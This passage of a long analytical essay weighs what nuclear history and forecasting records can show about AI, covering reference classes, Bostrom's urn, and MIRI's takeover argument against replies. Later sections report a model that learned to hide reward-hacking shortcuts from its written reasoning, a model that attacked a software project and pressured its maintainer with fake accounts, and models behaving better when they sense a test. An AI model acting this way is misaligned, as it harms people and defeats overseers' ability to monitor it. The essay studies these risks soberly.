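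When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone can say that the warning prevented it, so we should ask for evidence that people acted on the warning and that their action made a difference. There is some evidence of this in the early history of the bomb. Szilard, who feared that Germany would build one, persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite worked well in reactors. Ord thinks this probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water, which was scarcer and had a vulnerable supply. He adds that Soviet scientists did publish their graphite measurements, but the Germans seem not to have noticed.

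The same fear also helped produce the American bomb. Szilard got Einstein to sign the letter that alerted President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the British cost estimate, though wrong, helped make the project look affordable. Germany never came close to a weapon. Einstein said after the war that if he had known this, he would have done nothing. Ord considers the race reasonable given the information available, even though the forecast behind it did not come true.

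### The overall balance

Predictions of nuclear technology's overall effect have the worst record, partly because people still disagree about what that effect was. Strauss promised "an age of peace". Szilard and others hoped that such terrible weapons would make war pointless. Alfred Nobel had similarly wished in 1876 for a weapon that would make wars "altogether impossible". Whether these predictions and hopes were right depends on what prevented a third world war, which historians have not settled. Tyler Cowen's claim that nobody foresees the effects of radical technologies is too sweeping for the bomb, but it fits the overall effect much better.

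Some of nuclear technology's benefits and harms were foreseeable. None of the famous predictions mentions the air pollution that reactors prevented, which is their largest benefit so far by Kharecha and Hansen's estimate. But in 1976 the engineer Petr Beckmann published *The Health Hazards of Not Going Nuclear*, which argued that coal was the deadlier fuel. Activists could have read it, so their error on this point looks more like a failure to compare reactors with what would replace them than like bad luck.

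### The record of futurists

Famous predictions are a poor guide to how well people predict, because people remember Wells for being right and Strauss for being wrong. We also need to know how many novelists imagined weapons that never existed. One remedy is to grade everything a fixed group of people predicted. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research did this for three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and found that Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* that the record gave no reason to dismiss serious thinking about the next few decades.

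The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself, and found that all of them had poor records. He also thought Arb had graded too generously. The people he found with better records tended to know their subject in depth, but he had picked them from memory and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

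The two sides looked at different people, and graders can reasonably disagree about whether the same prediction came true. In 1964 Asimov wrote that an experimental fusion power plant or two would exist by 2014. By then there were experimental fusion reactors, but none had supplied electricity, so a generous grader would count the prediction as correct and a strict one would not. He also expected household appliances to run on radioactive batteries, which was clearly wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes vague wording and missing data as common obstacles to scoring old forecasts. Some are easy to score, such as a 1980 forecast quoted in the paper that there would be 6.35 billion people in 2000. There were about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

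### Forecasts over 25 years

A better remedy is to put the same questions to everyone in advance and count all the answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare long-range study of this kind. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts, questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power, with at least one test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons or proliferation.

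The table gives the average 25-year forecasts for some of the countries, from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power? | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, 1998 | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes, 2006 | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes, 1998 | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
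| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Over 25 years the specialists averaged 0.05 and the others 0.08. Giving every country the true average rate of 12 per cent, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10, so both groups knew something about the distant future and the specialists knew more.

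Knowledge of the subject did not improve predictions about borders. Specialists and others both averaged 0.15 over 25 years, only slightly better than the 0.17 from predicting the true average rate. A likely reason is that building a bomb requires a few identifiable things, such as technical means and a government that wants one, whereas borders change in many different ways.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study has serious limits. Only three of the countries acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, India, had already exploded a device in 1974, so the question there was whether it would openly arm itself. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and say the result came from "easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per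 cent of the answers were zero. The specialists would have kept their lead if Iran had built a bomb, but it would have shrunk if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, specialists put it at 11 per cent and the others at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse than the others if someone had used one before 2007. For the next 100 years the two groups gave similar estimates, 40 and 42 per cent, so even a reader who trusts the specialists' record learns little from it about the longer-term risk.

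## What a comparison with nuclear technology can show about AI

Even if we settled whether nuclear technology has done more good than harm, we would have only one case. To see how much one case can tell us about AI, suppose that every powerful technology has the same unknown chance of doing more good than harm. If we have no idea what that chance is, we can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Our first estimate is then the average of these values, 1/2.

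Now suppose that one powerful technology clearly turns out well. High values become more plausible than low ones, because a success is nine times as likely if the chance is 90 per cent as it is if the chance is 10 per cent. Weighting every value in this way raises the average to 2/3. One clear failure would lower it to 1/3. After s successes in n cases, the estimate for the next case is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

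This is Laplace's rule of succession. But the nuclear case isn't clear, because nobody has established how likely a nuclear war is. If we think there is a 50 per cent chance that nuclear technology has done more good than harm, the estimate for AI is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as it was before the comparison. If we are 80 per cent sure that it has done more good, the estimate is 0.6. So the nuclear comparison gives little basis for confidence about AI. Even someone who counts only nuclear power stations, which have very likely saved lives compared with coal plants, and calls the case a success would reach an estimate of at most 2/3.

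Even these small changes overstate how much one example should move the estimate. Someone who already had ten good technologies and ten bad ones in mind would also start at 1/2, but one more good technology would raise their estimate only to 12/23, or 52 per cent.

Aaronson asks how often confident people are right, so he draws on different cases, but the same arithmetic applies. If we start with no idea, the antinuclear activists' mistake lowers our estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. Adding the scientists behind the Franck report, who confidently and correctly predicted a nuclear arms race, raises it back to 1/2.

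### Twenty successes out of twenty

Even a longer record of good outcomes does not by itself show that the next technology's expected net impact is positive, because it leaves out how large the gains and losses are. If twenty powerful technologies have all turned out well, the estimated chance that the next one will too is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. But if a good technology brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 30, the expected net impact of the next one is 21/22 × 1 − 1/22 × 30 = −0.41. The expected impact is positive only if the loss is less than 21 times the gain, and an existential catastrophe could be far worse than that.

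None of the twenty failed, so the 1/22 chance of failure comes from the uniform prior. Someone who saw the same twenty successes but began with even odds that powerful technologies never fail, and otherwise used the uniform prior, would now put the chance of failure at 1/484, or 0.2 per cent. The expected net impact would then be positive unless the loss was more than 483 times the gain.

The rule treats the cases as independent, but technologies often succeed for the same reasons. If most of the twenty turned out well because governments had decades to regulate them, they are weak evidence about a technology that may not allow as much time. If they are only as informative as four independent cases, the estimate falls to 5/6. The twenty are also not a random sample, because people remember printing and vaccination more readily than leaded petrol and asbestos insulation. If a complete list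 also had twenty failures, the estimate would be 21/42, or 1/2.

The list has the same survivorship problem as the record of nuclear peace, since a technology that ended civilisation might leave nobody to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but its reasoning also applies to inventions.

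Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that humanity's survival is still evidence of low risk. In Thomas's example, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the Mediterranean diet. He learns nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because he would have found ten survivors even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas concludes that humanity's survival is evidence in the same way as in the second case.

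If each of the twenty technologies had carried a 20 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would have been only about 1 in 87. On Thomas's view, our survival makes it very unlikely that the risks were that high. But this evidence concerns only the technologies people have already built, and AI may be more dangerous than any of them.

### Reference class tennis

In some fields, predicting from past cases works well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once part of a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years. One member recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years and that about 40 per cent had never finished. Kahneman's team took eight years. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses his story to introduce reference class forecasting, which predicts how a project will go from the outcomes of similar past projects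 instead of trying to foresee the specific events that will delay it. Planners start with their own best guess, move it towards the average for similar projects and widen the margin of error.

The method depends on finding a suitable class, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls "both art and science". Other curriculum teams were a natural choice because they differed from Kahneman's no more than from one another. No such group exists for AI, and different classes can give different probabilities for the same event, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach noted in a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

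Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to Tyler Cowen's argument from unpredictability, gives an extreme example of how the estimated risk depends on the comparison chosen. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed humanity, so the rate is about zero. But a more intelligent species has also succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. By Alexander's count, the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, so the rate is about 100 per cent. People on the internet forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against taking part in it.

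Laplace's rule gives a probability of extinction of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, when applied to the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, when applied to the species. Giving the two classes equal weight produces 47 per cent, and giving inventions nine times as much weight produces 10 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the weights, which have to come from an argument about what AI is like.

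Both classes have obvious faults. No early human species designed its successor or could have switched it off. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* also seem to have lived at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years, and most people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry, so "wiped out" is too simple. The inventions could not make plans. Aaronson writes that if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, it is in important respects like every other technology, "from stone tools to computers". That seems right, but it means the class of inventions fits AI only if the main danger is absent, so using the class to show that AI is safe assumes the answer.

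A more systematic approach can still produce very different estimates. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects many possible reference classes for AI risk and several measures within each. One class treats humans as a newly superintelligent species and estimates the share of resources they control, using measures such as the land they have modified and the decline of wildlife. The figures range from less than one in ten billion to 50 per cent. Their weighted average is 6 per cent, but their geometric mean, which gives very small figures much more influence, is 0.014 per cent. People who agree on the class and the data can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 400 because they average differently.

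### Fire, printing, electricity and the bomb

Most comparisons in public debate are looser than this. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, call them "gestalt analogies" because they convey that AI is historically important without specifying which property it shares with the other technology. Someone who compares AI with the printing press might mean that it spreads information widely, weakens established authorities or changes culture quickly. The table shows what people usually seem to mean by each comparison and a relevant difference that the comparison leaves out.

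| AI compared with | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Dangerous, but too useful to give up | A fire cannot pursue a goal |
| Printing | Changes how knowledge spreads | A press only copies what people have written |
| Electricity | Useful in almost every industry | Electric current does not make decisions |
| Nuclear technology | Could cause destruction on a global scale | Bombs are hard to make and have few uses |

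Cowen compares AI with fire and printing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, arguing that comparisons with electricity and printing draw attention away from national security. Their choice is reasonable for planning how to prevent a disaster. But they chose these technologies for their capacity to cause mass destruction, so it would be circular to use them as evidence that AI will do more harm than good. It would also be circular to choose fire because it turned out well and then use it as evidence that AI will too.

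Qadri and colleagues also distinguish two types of consequence. Structural consequences follow from how a technology works, while contingent ones depend on choices that people and institutions make. Printing necessarily made it possible to produce thousands of identical texts, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translations of the Bible and princes willing to protect the reformers. The distinction is useful for nuclear technology too. An ordinary uranium reactor always produces some plutonium, but nothing in physics required the United States and the Soviet Union to build tens of thousands of warheads, or American reactors to become so expensive.

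Most of what determines whether nuclear technology does more good than harm is contingent in this way. So even if AI worked much like nuclear technology, we could not assume that its balance of good and harm would be similar. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about which factors are structural and which are contingent. For example, the difficulty of tracing how an AI model reached an answer may be structural, because tracing it is impossible, or contingent, because companies have invested too little in finding out.

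### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventions, including nuclear weapons, to balls that humanity draws from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, and none has been black. Bostrom attributes the lack of black balls to luck, because humanity has not been especially careful about which balls it draws and cannot put a ball back.

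Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make. Suppose that in 1933 Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and someone else would have found it eventually. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Among billions of people, a few would have been willing to destroy a city. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody chose this or could have known it beforehand.

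Bostrom calls the claim that the urn contains a black ball the "vulnerable world hypothesis". More exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance are much stronger. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

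Drawing a run of white balls from the urn does not prove that the next ball is safe. In *A toy model for technological existential risk*, Harling (2020) tried to quantify the risk. He defined a black ball as a technology that causes human extinction and applied Laplace's rule. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is m ÷ (n + m + 1), so the result depends on what counts as a draw.

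| What counts as one draw | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|
| Each of the past 10,000 years | 1% |
| Each of the past 250 years | 28% |
| Each year of one person's life since 1750 | 62% |
| Each $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 90% |

The formula gives roughly the share of all draws, past and future, that will happen in the coming century. Harling expects world output over the next hundred years to be almost ten times the total since 1750, so by that measure nearly all the draws are still to come and the record of safe draws hardly matters. He warns against taking the model too literally. One commenter objected that Laplace's rule makes a black ball certain to appear eventually, even if the urn contains none. The model also leaves out what people know about particular technologies and the possibility that one invention makes another less dangerous, as vaccines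 do for engineered viruses.

People can also disagree about the colour of the balls already drawn from the urn. Bostrom suggests that the inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases that followed those voyages, among the upheavals that societies eventually absorbed into new institutions. Both descriptions can be true, because the new institutions were mostly those of the conquerors. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable but thinks its worst outcomes may have no precedent.

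### Likenesses and differences

If we can't find the right class, we can still ask whether AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make a good outcome more or less likely.

AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in medicine, education, science and nearly every other kind of work. Nuclear technology has far fewer uses. This is a reason to expect larger benefits from AI, but it also means more ways to cause harm, and restrictions on dangerous uses are more likely to obstruct good ones. AI's wider range of uses therefore makes its impact larger, but is little evidence of whether that impact will be good or bad overall. The contrast is also easy to exaggerate. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where peaceful use ended.

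Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. This difference does not clearly make either benefit or harm more likely. Companies have to make products that people want to buy, which favours benefits, but they can also gain by releasing a product before a competitor does, even if it needs more testing. Government control did not guarantee safety. The first use of nuclear technology was to destroy two cities, and there were about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

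The ease of copying AI models is a stronger reason for concern. Makrehchi contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities, with AI models, which spread easily once someone has released their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This makes AI more like Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and metal. Copying spreads the benefits too, but a few destructive users might do damage that millions of well-meaning ones could not undo. How much this matters depends on what the models can do and on whether defenders can use them equally well.

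Agency may be the most important difference between AI and nuclear technology. AI systems may increasingly plan, act and coordinate with one another, which warheads cannot do. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a separate threat from rival states and terrorists. An AI system that can plan might also catch accidents and attacks that people would miss. But agency adds a way of failing that nuclear technology never had, so we cannot estimate its likelihood from the nuclear record.

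The table lists some further comparisons, most of them from Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses | Both | Both | Neither; large gains and large losses are possible |
| Pace of development | Slower | Very fast | Harm, because institutions have less time to adapt |
| Ease of detection | Materials are radioactive | Software is hard to monitor | Harm, because agreements are harder to verify |
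| Essential input | Uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Benefit, if governments can track the chips |
| Agreement about the danger | Stronger after Hiroshima | Weak | Harm, because there is less support for precautions |

Some of these entries are debatable. Software develops quickly, but developers can also correct it quickly. Inspectors would find chips harder to detect than radioactive material, although according to one work that Hatz reviews, the problem could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Setting up the first international nuclear authority took until more than a decade after the war, and some of its founders doubted that they could prevent the spread at all.

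More of the differences point towards harm than benefit, but counting them doesn't settle the question. Those that point towards harm mostly raise the chance of a catastrophe, while general usefulness raises the ordinary gains, and the table doesn't measure how large these effects are. The reasons are also about AI itself, so the ease of copying it would be just as worrying if nuclear technology had been a complete success.

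### How researchers use the analogy

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The works cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz's central finding is that much of this research does not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology, because it uses the analogy for other purposes. This finding bears on a common criticism of such lessons, which is that the two technologies are too different.

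Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about AI. Under mutual assured destruction, each side avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Another work in the review combines the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races, and finds that investing in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

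The comparison with nuclear technology also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one explanation is that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that preserved one country's lead might fail for the same reason. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive. Many researchers doubt that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI because software is much harder to inspect than uranium, so some of them have proposed controls on chips instead.

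The third use is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Putting the most dangerous computing resources under an international monopoly sounds extreme, but governments seriously considered something similar for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

None of this requires a verdict on whether nuclear technology has done more good than harm. A diplomat can learn just as much from the failure of the Baruch Plan whether or not nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. For the same reason, these uses of the comparison give us no evidence about whether AI is likely to do more good than harm. Some of the researchers themselves warn that nuclear history is a single case, and that we can't observe how things would have gone otherwise.

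The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether the lessons they draw are correct. Hatz included only works that discussed a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so writers who think we can learn nothing from nuclear history are largely missing. The lessons may also become outdated quickly. Early works in the review focused on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to anticipate the bomb, while recent ones more often focus on later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that, before researchers have finished studying the most relevant part of nuclear history, a different part becomes more relevant.

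## Arguments about AI that need no historical comparison

A confident view of AI can be reasonable even if the comparison with nuclear technology is weak. An engineer who has calculated the load on a bridge can be confident that it will stand without counting how many other bridges have fallen. Some people argue similarly from how AI works or how it spreads, and their arguments might justify confidence without support from history.

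In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues trace most expert disagreement to two questions: whether AI will soon far exceed human ability, and whether people will be able to control it if it does. Experts who think AI will soon reach that level and that people won't be able to control it expect extinction or permanent subjugation. Those who think people will be able to control such an AI believe that whoever builds it first could dominate the world. Others expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the system of states.

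### Predicting the endpoint but not the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the same argument more compactly:

1. AI will not stop at human level. Computer chips are much faster than neurons, companies can keep adding more of them, and AI can help to improve AI.
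2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because nobody can solve long and difficult problems without finding ways round obstacles.
3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Developers do not write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot read its goals from the numbers.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less human interference, so an AI with the wrong goals would take what people need to live.
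5. It would win the conflict, because it would think faster and invent better technology.

A system can have a goal, as the word is used here, without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning only in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win. Chess also shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it, since anyone who plays Stockfish can expect to lose without being able to predict which moves will beat them.

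Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept Aaronson's complaint about detailed scenarios. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, but the online supplement *Resources for Part II* describes this as one of many routes to the same outcome. If there were 1,000 separate routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.05 per cent, nobody should believe a story about any one of them, but the total risk would be 50 per cent.

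The endpoint still needs its own support, and the chess comparison provides only part of it. We know Stockfish's goal because programmers designed it to win. The main dispute is over what a superintelligence would try to do, so the comparison supports the fifth premise much better than the third.

To support the third premise, MIRI argues that most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity. Our ignorance of the details does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win does not make its odds 50 per cent. This is right, but we know the odds in a lottery because every ticket has the same chance. Training does not pick a goal at random from all possible goals, so we cannot use the proportion that are deadly to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

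MIRI also argues that training may give an AI preferences that match what its developers want only in familiar conditions. In the same way, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well and gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them eat well until they invented junk food.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since a child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will predictably come to think so too. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that when they have misbehaved, their motives have not been especially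 alien. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI's goals would be almost random, but weaker reasons to think its goals would be safe, since human motives include ambition and spite.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory is unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss any friendly behaviour as an act. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office. But the theory makes some testable predictions. MIRI warned that penalising a model for dangerous thoughts during training could drive those thoughts "underground". In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for the shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took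 without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. MIRI had predicted this kind of failure, though it is far from a plot to kill everyone.

### One attempt or many

Even if training often goes wrong, developers might notice the fault and correct it in the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will eventually stop working because of what they call the "gap between before and after". People can study an AI's failures while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, every safety measure has to work the first time. Their conclusion depends mostly on this premise, because without it developers could correct a bad goal after finding it.

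Collier argues that the premise requires a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, which the book hardly defends. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be difficult to shut down but could not conquer the world. This would give people time to observe problems and fix them.

Bensinger (2025), in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, defends MIRI's position with the example of a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The general's loyalty while he is weak is poor evidence of what he will do once he has an army, even if the army grows slowly. So the gap can exist without a jump, and Collier's objection is too strong.

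But the example has only one, patient general. Suppose there are 100 AI models with bad goals, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of trying something blatant before it is strong enough to succeed. The chance that at least one of them gives people a warning in this way is 95 per cent. That chance would be lower if the models had similar training and so made similar decisions. People would also still have to respond to the warning.

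The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This supports MIRI's view that an AI can pass an ethics test without behaving ethically.

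The incident also offers some support to the other side, because people caught the misconduct while it was still harmless, and newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. However, the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests, and nobody yet knows how much.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts two further steps. First, an AI that wanted to take over might fail, because intelligence is not the same as power and billions of people and other AI systems could resist. Second, society would change before a superintelligence arrived. Kraus found it implausible that, at the start of the story of Sable, developers do no real safety testing on an AI that can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

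MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene. If somebody builds a superintelligence, the catastrophe they describe requires four more steps: its goals are incompatible with human survival, developers fail to correct them in time, the AI defeats all resistance, and the result is extinction or something as bad. If each step is about 97 per cent likely given the ones before it, the overall risk is 90 per cent. If each is 70 per cent likely, the risk is 24 per cent, and if each is 50 per cent likely, it is about 6 per cent.

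Splitting an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely, because people forget that the later steps often become more probable once the first has happened. Bensinger calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". He adds that optimism also depends on several conditions: alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers intend) must be fairly easy, there must be enough time, and even the least careful company must get it right. He thinks it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure that all of these will hold. Bensinger is answering the philosopher Will MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent. MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin.

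If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI's net impact is negative whatever else it does. But their argument covers only loss of control, and only of superintelligence built by roughly current methods. It makes a risk estimate far below 1 per cent hard to defend, since that would require great confidence that at least one of the argument's four steps will fail. It does not justify an estimate of 90 per cent, because three of the steps depend on how people and untested machines will behave.

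### What cheap intelligence could do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a detailed case for optimism in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

How much good these geniuses could do depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, or the laws of physics may limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Amodei gives nuclear power as one example of a technology that works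 but has achieved less than it could because of regulation or misplaced fears.

His key premise is that these returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

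Even if AI speeds up research tenfold, clinical trials can limit how much sooner each cure arrives. Suppose a new drug takes six years of research and six years of trials. If AI makes the research ten times faster and the trials take as long as before, the drug arrives after 6.6 years instead of 12. Amodei answers that most discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists can pursue many at once. This could bring ten times as many drugs, but it would also take far more laboratories, trial patients and regulators.

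Mathematics is a good test of what intelligence can do alone, because it requires no patients or laboratories. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page proof, found by an internal model, that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

Results in medicine are impressive too, but they show less about how soon patients will benefit. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. The cases were simulated, so the study does not show that real patients recover more often. OpenAI said that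 11 per cent of the new proteins its GPT-6 models designed attached to their targets (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, November 2026). That rate is useful to a drug designer, but scientists still had to make and test the proteins, and attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine. So there is strong evidence that AI can do some of the thinking, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a century of medical progress in a decade.

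### From large benefits to a good outcome

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". It argues that the benefits could be enormous but leaves open how likely they are to outweigh the harms. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about what could go wrong. He worries about AI systems that pursue their own aims, terrorists who use them to cause destruction, dictators or companies that use them to seize power, mass unemployment, and the shock of very rapid change.

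Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. In his experience, neat theories about how a model will behave are often wrong, and models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training data instead of a single fixed goal. But he still worries that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. He thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", which is a judgement about people and has little to do with the returns to intelligence.

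High returns to intelligence can also make the harms larger. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) points out that even a perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult. An AI that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing diseases. Nielsen expects science to eventually discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He admits that this is partly an intuition, and that economists tend not to share it. In the break-even formula, a more powerful AI increases the gain but may also increase the risk.

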